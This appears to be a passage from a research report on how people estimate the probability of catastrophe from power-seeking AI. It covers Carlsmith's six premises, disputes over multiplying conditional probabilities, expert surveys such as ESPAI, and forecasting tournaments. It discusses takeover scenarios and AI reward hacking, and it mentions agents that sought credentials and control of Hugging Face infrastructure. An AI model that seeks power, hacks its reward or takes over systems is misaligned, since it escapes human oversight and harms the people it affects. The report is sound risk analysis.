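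Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections, and it leans towards effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI. The five forecasters who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining gave 14%. Selection therefore probably explains part of the gap with Good Judgment's panel, but 14% is still high. Some of Samotsvety's members are superforecasters, so people with strong records on short-term questions can evidently hold either view.

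## Why the result is small but not zero

Multiplying six probabilities can give a very small result even when the doubt about each step is ordinary. A person who gives each step 60% considers every step more likely than not, but the total is only 4.7%. At 80% for each step the total is 26%, and at 90% it is 53%. To think catastrophe more likely than not, a person has to give each step about 89%.

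It is also hard to get a total close to zero. Six steps at 30% each give 0.07%, or about one chance in 1,400. Someone who gives five steps 80% each would have to put the sixth at 0.3% to bring the total down to 0.1%. Thorstad's near-zero total depended on two answers of 0.5% or lower. Few people are that sure of anything about future AI, so most totals are small but not negligible. Some critics suspect that these totals depend more on the number of steps than on evidence about AI.

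### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him at best an even chance at each. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the forecast to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy.

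Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on a wiki about mathematics and AI, accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in 2015, when few people expected Trump to win. The clearer mistake was in Silver's estimates for the later stages. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages, and Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance at 75%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than Silver had assumed, and his figures for the last two should have reflected that from the start.

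Estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of several stages can also come out low for other reasons. Some stages may not be necessary. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump already had enough delegates to avoid one. People also tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, and a motivated sceptic can split a story into more stages. At 50% each, three stages give 12.5% and six give 1.6%, whatever the story is about. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method.

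Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He noticed that Carlsmith's 5% fell between 1.6%, which someone would get by being moderately unsure about each of six steps, and 12.5%, which they would get with three steps. Soares's own three-step estimate had been 77%, but when he quickly assigned probabilities to all six steps, their product was 69%. He took the gap as a sign that even he hadn't raised the later probabilities enough.

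Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. In a reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman pointed out that each probability in the post was conditional on the earlier steps. For example, Kaufman thought it unlikely that simulating a frozen person's brain would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. Kaufman agreed that it is hard to imagine such a world vividly enough. But two failures are not much evidence against a method, and businesses often use this one to predict what share of potential customers will buy. According to Kaufman, it works much better than guessing the share directly.

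The mathematics supports Kaufman, because if the conditional probabilities are right, their product is the right probability for the whole chain. But the product leaves out any catastrophe that skips a step. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith guessed that such cases account for less than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If so, including them would less than double his total.

Listing the steps also exposes disagreements that a single total would hide, such as the one between Wallace and the software engineer.

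### Listing what has to go right

Soares also objected that Carlsmith listed the steps required only for catastrophe, and not for survival. Carlsmith's case for catastrophe is conjunctive (all six steps must be true), which makes survival disjunctive (the failure of any one step is enough). Soares thinks instead that survival requires many things to go right.

To show how this changes the arithmetic, Soares supposed that survival required at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research culture that handles the problem competently. Someone trying to be moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares didn't hold those estimates, but each looks as reasonable as the ones in Carlsmith's list.

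A person who accepted both 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival would contradict themselves, because the two have to add up to 100%. Soares therefore recommends making both lists and working out which numbers have to change. Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. If people had even a 30% chance of surviving when at least one condition was missing, the total chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to 46%.

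Soares later published a much longer list of conditions for avoiding ruin in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, under the username So8res (2022). A workable plan for using powerful AI safely has to exist, and a leading organisation has to adopt it. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers under great pressure have to tell real solutions from fake ones, and nobody can leak the technology to a less careful group. Soares put the chance of ruin above 90%.

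He anticipated the objection that he was committing the same fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the items are related, since a world competent enough to manage one would probably manage others. Adding items therefore can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. The same reasoning limits how far a sceptic can lower the risk estimate by adding steps to the other list.

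A single step in the argument can also be true in more than one way. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies this to the claim that AI able to do science and engineering would quickly outperform people. Such an AI might do so through speed or mathematical ability, for example, and any one large advantage could be enough. If three advantages each had an independent 40% chance of being enough, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was.

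Lifland preferred to ask how humanity could reach safety, and compared that task to strategy board games, in which good players aim for positions from which they will probably win. When asked about catastrophe instead, people are tempted to picture one system and judge whether it would succeed, but the danger continues for as long as anyone can build another. For example, a 2% chance of disaster each year becomes a 45% chance over 30 years.

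Carlsmith thought that asking about a good future was too broad, because a good future also depends on how people use safe AI and on unrelated disasters. Lifland replied that a forecaster could leave those out and still ask which arrangements would be stable. This reply seems right, and it matters most for Carlsmith's damage and disempowerment premises, which have to cover every system deployed before 2070, including those built long after the first.

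### When the steps share a cause

Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. Each of the six steps has a 95% chance in a careless world and a 25% chance in a careful one. The chance of all six is then 74% in the careless world and almost zero in the careful one, so the overall chance is 37%. Multiplying the average chance of each step, which is 60%, would wrongly give the same 4.7% as before.

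The mistake is using 60% for more than one step. If the first step happens, the world is more likely to be a careless one, so the probability of the second step rises to 80%. The third is then 90%, the fourth 94%, and the last two 95% each, which gives a product of 37% for all six steps. Conditional probabilities therefore give the right total, but a person has to raise them much faster than may feel natural.

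Carlsmith's six steps probably share some causes. He suggested a sudden jump in AI's abilities and general incompetence in how the world responds. A jump would make it harder both to align the systems in time and to stop them afterwards. But he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and when AI arrives. He was also considering a higher figure for disempowerment, because a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage from AI may well be one that loses control altogether.

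Safety engineers use a related model, called the Swiss cheese model, in which an accident happens only when a hazard passes through a hole in every layer of protection. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use a similar model for AI risk. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that someone with no reason to think each layer more likely to hold than to fail, or the reverse, should give doom a higher probability than a first reading of the model would give, because of how the layers are related.

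### When the steps themselves are uncertain

Now suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each step has a 95% or a 25% chance. The steps no longer share a cause, so the mean total is again 4.7%, but the median is only 1.3%. In one case out of 64, every step gets the high figure and the total is 74%, and a few cases like that raise the mean. Most totals are much lower because one or two low figures make the product small, and no later step can exceed 100% to make up for them.

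Alex Bates, who posts as Froolow, based the essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* on this asymmetry. The essay won a $25,000 third prize from Open Philanthropy, but the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

Bates collected answers to a version of Carlsmith's questions from 42 people, recruited through websites where AI risk is a common topic. A spreadsheet then combined the answers 5,000 times, each time taking one answer for each step, possibly from different people, and multiplying them. About half the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher.

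The mean was 9.65%, but Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives much more weight to very low totals. Bates concluded that the risk is probably low.

Among other objections, readers of the essay argued that a bettor should use the ordinary mean. Suppose a player wins only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. The chance of winning is then either 1% or 49%, and the fair odds are based on the mean, 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and anyone who relied on it would turn down good bets.

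Bates replied that the spread matters more than the choice of average. If houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance of catching fire each year and other houses have 1%, a buyer should find out who did the wiring before deciding. This is a good argument for research into which kind of world we live in. But until someone does that research, the probability of catastrophe is still the mean.

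Mixing different people's answers is a more serious problem. In one reader's example, Aida gives all six steps 10% and Bjorn gives them all 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn, with a mean of 47%. Picking each step's answer at random from Aida or Bjorn gives a mean of 2.6%. But they probably disagree about something that affects every step, and mixing their answers treats the six disagreements as unrelated. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds from 1.6% to 2.3%.

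The headline figure also depended heavily on a few extreme answers. At a reader's suggestion, Bates removed the lowest and highest tenth of the answers to each question and got about 7%.

### Reasons people give for low figures

The format can distort an estimate, but people also have substantive reasons for low probabilities. Many expect developers to correct faults gradually. Carlsmith told Soares that it would be misleading to imagine people pressing a big red button once and hoping for the best. He expects developers to try systems in limited settings and take away the systems' access when problems appear. He also expects developers to have years of experience with systems advanced enough to show what the real problems are, and help from weaker AI in solving them.

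The world may also take a long time to rely on a new system. Carlsmith doubts that an army would put its nuclear weapons under the control of the first advanced AI it obtained, and he notes how slowly people adopted electricity and self-driving cars. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* likewise argues that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical. Slow adoption is less reassuring about systems that can do harm before anyone adopts them, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while they were still being tested.

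Companies have a commercial incentive to fix many faults, because hardly anyone would pay for an assistant that keeps misunderstanding instructions or tries to hack its own reward. Even a careless company therefore has to solve part of the alignment problem. The incentive is strongest for faults that customers notice. It is much weaker for a tendency to seek power in rare circumstances, because a system with that fault could still be useful every day.

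Smaller disasters might provoke a strong response, as the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did. Carlsmith imagines a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone stops it. He can picture research bans afterwards, and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agrees that such a disaster might change minds but thinks AI is unlikely to fail at exactly that scale. He expects the world to fail to learn from anything smaller, as he thinks it failed to learn from Covid-19, which did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling.

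Finally, disempowering everyone would be difficult. Carlsmith finds takeover scenarios harder to construct without engineered viruses, microscopic machines and the ability to hack almost anything. An AI could still persuade people, make money or seize ordinary weapons, but it is less clear that it could defeat all of humanity that way. Soares thinks the more exotic abilities are well within reach of an advanced system. This disagreement probably explains more of the low totals than any other, since Good Judgment's superforecasters differed from Carlsmith mainly on the steps after large-scale damage.

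### Reasons for not going to zero

Even committed sceptics usually give a probability above zero. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI, and the sceptical group gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

One reason is that any argument for a tiny probability could be wrong. Suppose a person calculates a risk of 0.01% but sees a 5% chance that the calculation is badly mistaken, in which case the risk would be 10%. The overall estimate is then about 0.5%, or about 50 times the calculated figure. The same doubt would lower an estimate of 99% to about 95%, so it is a reason to avoid both extremes.

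A low estimate is not necessarily cautious. Giving catastrophe a 0.1% chance means being 99.9% sure of avoiding it, and that confidence also needs reasons. Carlsmith worried that people consider it virtuous to doubt whatever claim is in front of them, so he restated his premises as claims about what would go well.

The individual steps are also hard to rule out. Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists holes in the argument, but it begins with two of Carlsmith's reasons to expect goal-directed AI: such AI would be useful, and training might produce it unintentionally. Someone could put the probability of that step near zero only if they were very sure that neither reason holds.

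People also can't count on everyone to leave a dangerous system alone. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but they would seize power if they saw a good chance. In a pandemic or a close election, somebody would be strongly tempted to use them. Any one use might be fairly safe, but a near-zero estimate requires confidence that all the uses together will be safe, over decades and in every country able to build such systems.

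## Surveys of AI researchers

The multi-step estimates come from a few dozen people. Surveys have asked thousands of AI researchers simpler questions. ESPAI is the largest survey to ask them for probabilities of catastrophe, and most of its respondents had no special interest in the subject. In 2023, only about one in ten had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

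### How ESPAI works

AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it looked for the email address of everyone who published in 2022 at five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question. The 2022 survey covered only two of these conferences and received 738 replies.

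The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts first offered $50 to one trial group and nothing to another. The group offered money replied much more often, so AI Impacts then offered $50 to everyone. The questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes. AI Impacts sent at least four reminders after the invitation.

The survey software showed each respondent a random selection of the questions. As with the timeline questions, it also randomly assigned respondents different versions of a question, so a large difference between the answers to two versions probably comes from the wording.

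The results below are from October 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the survey (ESPAI), still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* quotes a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%, a quarter put it at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. These may be the 2024 ESPAI results, but the link is too uncertain to rely on.

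### The question about power

In the ESPAI question closest to dangerous instrumental goals, respondents rated how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Between 649 and 667 people rated each trait, on a scale from "very unlikely" (under 10%) to "very likely" (over 90%). "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median below "even chance" (40–60%), so at least half the respondents put it below 40%.

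There was no consensus on any of the eleven traits, including this one. Grace and colleagues report that no more than 55% of respondents answered "very likely" or "very unlikely" about any of them. Agreement was strongest on less alarming traits. According to the 2024 preprint of the same study, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that some would frequently surprise people.

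These answers are a little odd together, because gaining access or resources is often an unexpected way to achieve a goal. Someone who expects AI to find unexpected ways to achieve goals therefore has some reason to expect it to seek power. Respondents may have pictured something like a machine trying to take over a government, rather than a program that collects passwords. The question didn't define power, set a minimum amount of it or ask whether the designers had intended the behaviour.

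Taken literally, the question covers some behavior that has already occurred. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 sought login credentials and control of shared infrastructure, 17 years before the date in the question. Either most respondents had a stricter standard in mind or they badly underestimated how soon this would happen. In either case, "below 40%" is not a usable estimate of event B, because it includes power-seeking that designers intend, which B excludes, and covers only the years to 2043, well short of the end of a 30-to-40-year window.

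A second set of questions tested opinion on the theory itself. Respondents read a short argument by Stuart Russell, which includes the claim that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire resources in order to succeed at its task. That is close to a statement of instrumental convergence. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 1,322 people judged whether the argument points at an important problem:

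| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| not a real problem | 5% |
| not an important problem | 9% |
| moderately important | 32% |
| very important | 41% |
| among the most important in the field | 13% |

In addition, 57% considered the problem harder than other problems in AI, although only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now.

Few AI researchers therefore dismiss the argument. But the passage also includes a separate claim, that human values are hard to specify, and a respondent could have found only that part persuasive. These answers are also compatible with the low median for the power question, because a person can think a problem is very important while giving it a 10% chance of ever causing harm.

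### The extinction questions

ESPAI included four questions about catastrophe. Each respondent who reached the relevant part of the survey received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Nearly everyone also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
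|---|---|---|---|---|
| extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| the same, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| the same as the first, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The question about control is the most relevant here, because it leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe. It also received the highest answers, even though a catastrophe from loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe and so can't be more likely than AI catastrophe in general. No individual contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version of the question. But with groups this large, chance would produce such a gap between the means less than 1% of the time. The control question also had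 the higher mean in 2022, at 20.5% compared with 15.7% for the general question.

The narrower question probably made the outcome easier to imagine by mentioning a cause. If so, either the broader question led people to overlook some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, or the narrower one made its single cause too vivid. The data can't show which, so the range from 5% to 10% is a better summary than either figure alone.

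The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes is also much lower than the other three, even though that question assumes HLMI will exist. People who must divide 100 points among five outcomes may give fewer to the worst one than people who consider it alone.

All the means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. One respondent in ten gave at least a 25% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. In a separate question, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

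The median answer to the extinction questions was 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in Europe or North America. Academics and company researchers each had a median of 5%.

The answers about control also set a lower bound on B if respondents were picturing systems that act on goals nobody intended. B must be at least as likely as any catastrophe that depends on it, so half of the respondents would have to give B at least 10%, and more than 10% if they thought people could contain some misaligned systems. The inference fails for anyone who was picturing something else, such as a race between armies that people could no longer stop. ESPAI had no question about what respondents pictured.

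### Answers since 1972

Surveys had asked AI researchers about catastrophe before ESPAI, and several used the same five outcomes.

| Survey | Median for "extremely bad" | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, all groups | – | 18% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors only | – | 8% |
| ESPAI 2016 | 5% | – |
| Zhang and others, 2019 | 2% | – |
| ESPAI 2022 | 5% | 14% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 5% | 9% |

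In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom give a chance of about one in three that superintelligence turns out bad or extremely bad for humanity. That figure depends heavily on whom they asked. The mean probability of an existential catastrophe was 24% among attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford and 18% among attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. It was 8% among the 100 most-cited authors in the field and 6% among members of the Greek association for AI. The conference-goers supplied 115 of the 170 replies and had attended events organised by the people surveying them. The other two groups average about 7%, close to ESPAI's 9% a decade later.

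Baobao Zhang and others surveyed authors from two leading conferences in 2019 and received 524 replies from 2,652 invitations, according to Grace and colleagues. The median answer was 2%, less than half of ESPAI's. However, people tend to answer such questions with a few round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. Both surveys found that the typical researcher considers catastrophe unlikely but does not consider the risk negligible.

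Asking researchers to agree or disagree with a statement, instead of asking for a probability, can make the field look more divided. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 36% of the 327 respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. Someone who gives such a catastrophe a 5% chance could reasonably have answered either way, depending on what they mean by "plausible".

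Researchers were divided about the risk of a machine takeover long before modern AI. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, described in 1973. Of those who answered a question about machines ultimately taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

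Between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the median probabilities of catastrophe did not change. This is surprising if less time to prepare makes disaster more likely. The mean probability of "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, but the means for the two extinction questions asked in both years barely moved, so the fall is not strong evidence that researchers became less worried.

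### Who replied

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not respond. If those who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the survey would overstate how worried the field is.

Grace defends the 15% response rate as normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. This comparison makes ESPAI's rate look slightly better than it should, since few surveys offer $50 for 15 minutes. The response rate alone can't show whether the people who didn't respond had different opinions.

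Grace and colleagues compared public information on 369 people who replied to the survey and 589 who did not. Respondents were 61% as likely as non-respondents to work in industry and 66% as likely to be women. Authors with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate. These differences do not seem to have changed the results much. For example, industry and academia had the same median, and 59% of the highly cited authors gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%, compared with 58% of all respondents. People in Asia also replied less often, and researchers educated there gave higher estimates of risk, so correcting for the lower response rate would raise the overall estimates.

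Very few people gave up when they saw the questions about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Grace calculates that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped an extinction question were among the least worried respondents.

Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the full sample. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause, so their answers are strong evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not raise the overall median.

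This doesn't fully settle the matter, because people who rarely think about AI risk may still differ from people who ignore the invitation. On the "extremely bad" question, 58% of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. A moderate link between opinion and participation could put that median at 2% or 3%, but serious concern would be rare in the field only if the link were much stronger.

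In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a quick way to explain why. Out of tens of thousands of invitations, only 12 people did so, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected from such research, including support for slowing AI down. Twelve answers are too few to measure how common each motive is, but they confirm that some people decline because of their opinions.

### Leading questions

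Other critics object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction, and that some made respondents assume HLMI would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

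The objection about HLMI applies to the "extremely bad" question but not to the three extinction questions, which don't ask respondents to assume that HLMI will arrive. Their medians are no lower, so the assumption probably doesn't explain the 5%. Van Erven's point about the missing mechanism is harder to answer. The median doubled when one version specified a cause in very general terms. A detailed scenario might raise the answers further by being vivid, or lower them by exposing weak steps. Carlsmith's six premises are one attempt to supply a mechanism, and the people who have worked through them disagree even more widely.

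Grace replies that half the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Critics also point out that some of AI Impacts' funding comes from organisations linked to effective altruism. Grace says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder. Grace also mentions having written at length against the case that AI poses an extinction risk.

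Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, notes that AI Impacts did not invite authors from the main AI ethics conferences. Those researchers might well have given lower estimates, since many consider concern about extinction a distraction from present harms. But they are a different population, and a survey of people who build and study AI systems can leave them out as long as its results are not presented as the view of every AI expert.

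Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, which is the most serious objection to treating the figures as forecasts. The survey doesn't ask respondents to justify their answers, and someone who spends 16 minutes on dozens of predictions can spend very little time on extinction. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that researchers know AI but have no special skill at forecasting. The survey is therefore good evidence of what AI researchers think when asked, but much weaker evidence of what will happen. People who answer "5%" may also mean a far smaller chance.

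### An open question

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* Their main question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", did not suggest any danger. In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published papers on AI. They offered no payment and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. They sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

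| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| malicious use | 10.6% |
| misuse | 9.9% |
| misinformation | 8.8% |
| jobs | 7.1% |
| hype | 5.1% |
| alignment and control | 4.0% |
| existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and that talk of catastrophe gives the public a distorted picture of the field. Only 9% of their respondents thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

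The 3.4% is a narrow measure of concern about uncontrolled AI. One answer in the "alignment and control" category was about making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not share our interests, which is very close to the subject of this report. Smaller categories covered superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk and alignment, they come to at most 12%, and probably somewhat less because some answers fell into several categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also cautions in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". Even the broader total is only about half the share of answers that mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI, which was nearly a quarter.

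ESPAI and the London survey can both be right because ESPAI asked researchers for the probability of extinction, while the London survey asked for the one thing that worries them most. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance at some point in the future, and is certain that AI is already spreading false news, would answer 5% to the first question and may well answer misinformation to the second.

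ESPAI's results support this explanation. Respondents rated how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, while catastrophe from a powerful system with badly set goals ranked further down. The people most likely to name uncontrolled AI as their greatest worry are presumably those who think disaster fairly likely. One in ten ESPAI respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, and roughly the same share of the London answers concerned uncontrolled AI.

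The London survey has a weaker sample in some respects. About 5% of the people invited completed the questionnaire, compared with 14% for ESPAI, and it did not pay people who had no interest in the subject to answer. It also included scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. But its results show that ESPAI's median estimate of 5% doesn't mean, as is commonly thought, that the typical AI researcher is preoccupied with extinction.

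O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. That is a reasonable warning, but their open question can't replace asking for probabilities, because someone who names rogue AI as their main worry might give it a 2% chance or an 80% chance.

### Why researchers disagree

Some of the spread comes from disagreement about whether human-level AI is coming. In the London survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. About 5% of that group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. People who doubted that such AI would arrive were much more likely to worry about hype.

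Familiarity with the arguments also seems to matter. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, and that those least familiar with them were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Similarly, in ESPAI, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought little about them.

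People who have read more about AI risk may be more worried because the arguments are good and convince those who study them. It may also be that people who already worry about AI read more about it, while people who find the idea silly stop early. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and a survey taken at a single time can't separate them. A better test would measure all respondents' opinions before and after a random half of them are given the arguments and the best replies.

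According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Field also found that experts fall into two camps. One sees AI as a tool that people can control and gives catastrophe a low probability, while the other sees it as an agent that people may be unable to control and gives catastrophe a high probability. A tool has no aims of its own that would lead it to seek power, so someone in the first camp may reject event B without considering later steps such as containment. The median estimate of a group that contains both camps may not represent either camp's view.

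## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Forecasting tournaments and expert panels involve far fewer people than surveys like ESPAI, but require much more work from each. Survey respondents answer after a few minutes' thought and never have to defend their answers. Tournament and panel participants write down their reasons, read other people's and forecast again. Organisers often pay them for accuracy, although this is hard to arrange when the question is about 2100.

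In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning between rounds, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in person. A panel on AI risks went through three such rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Tournaments, by contrast, let participants argue openly. Standing panels such as LEAP survey the same people repeatedly over years. In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a first-wave question about AI's effect on society by 2040. If most of the same people answer both times, a different result probably means their views have changed.

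### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Tournaments normally score forecasts once the outcome is known. A common rule sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Under this rule, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. For example, someone who believes the chance is 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 if they forecast 70% and 0.25 if they forecast 90%.

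This rule works badly for existential risk. Forecasters don't want to wait until 2100 to be paid, and they couldn't be paid at all after human extinction. The rule also barely penalizes errors about small probabilities. Someone who believes the chance is 1% but says 0.1% raises their expected penalty by only 0.00008, about a five-hundredth of the increase from saying 90% when they believe 70%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock conclude in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to a subject with such high stakes and such slow feedback.

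Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by paying people to predict what another group of forecasters will say. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this should reward accuracy. Forecasters who can't coordinate need an answer they can all converge on, and if they expect each other to aim for the truth, the best available estimate is the obvious choice.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method in a randomized experiment. Forecasters assigned to it were as accurate as those whose rewards depended on the actual outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

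Scoring forecasters on how well they predict another group's median also rewards them for predicting that group's mistakes. A forecaster who has good reasons to put a risk at 10% but expects the other group's median to be 1% will score best by answering 1%. Debate can help if the forecaster persuades the others first, but if everyone relies on the same mistaken assumption, the scoring won't reveal it. Unlike election forecasters, forecasters of human extinction have no earlier cases from which to learn how far to trust one another.

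### The 2022 tournament

Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, two of the researchers behind reciprocal scoring, also helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The tournament rewarded both accurate predictions and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

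The XPT asked about two AI outcomes. One was a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the other was extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000. The median forecasts were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
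| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate is about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2100 and almost six times for catastrophe. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure suggests that experts gave an AI catastrophe about a 25% chance of ending in extinction, and superforecasters about 18%. These rough figures suggest that the groups disagreed more about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity than about whether such a catastrophe would end in extinction.

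Both outcomes include human misuse of AI. Individual estimates also varied enormously around the medians. Excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate for extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Only 29 AI experts answered that question, so their 3% is a much less reliable measure of expert opinion than ESPAI's medians. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched a month after the tournament closed.

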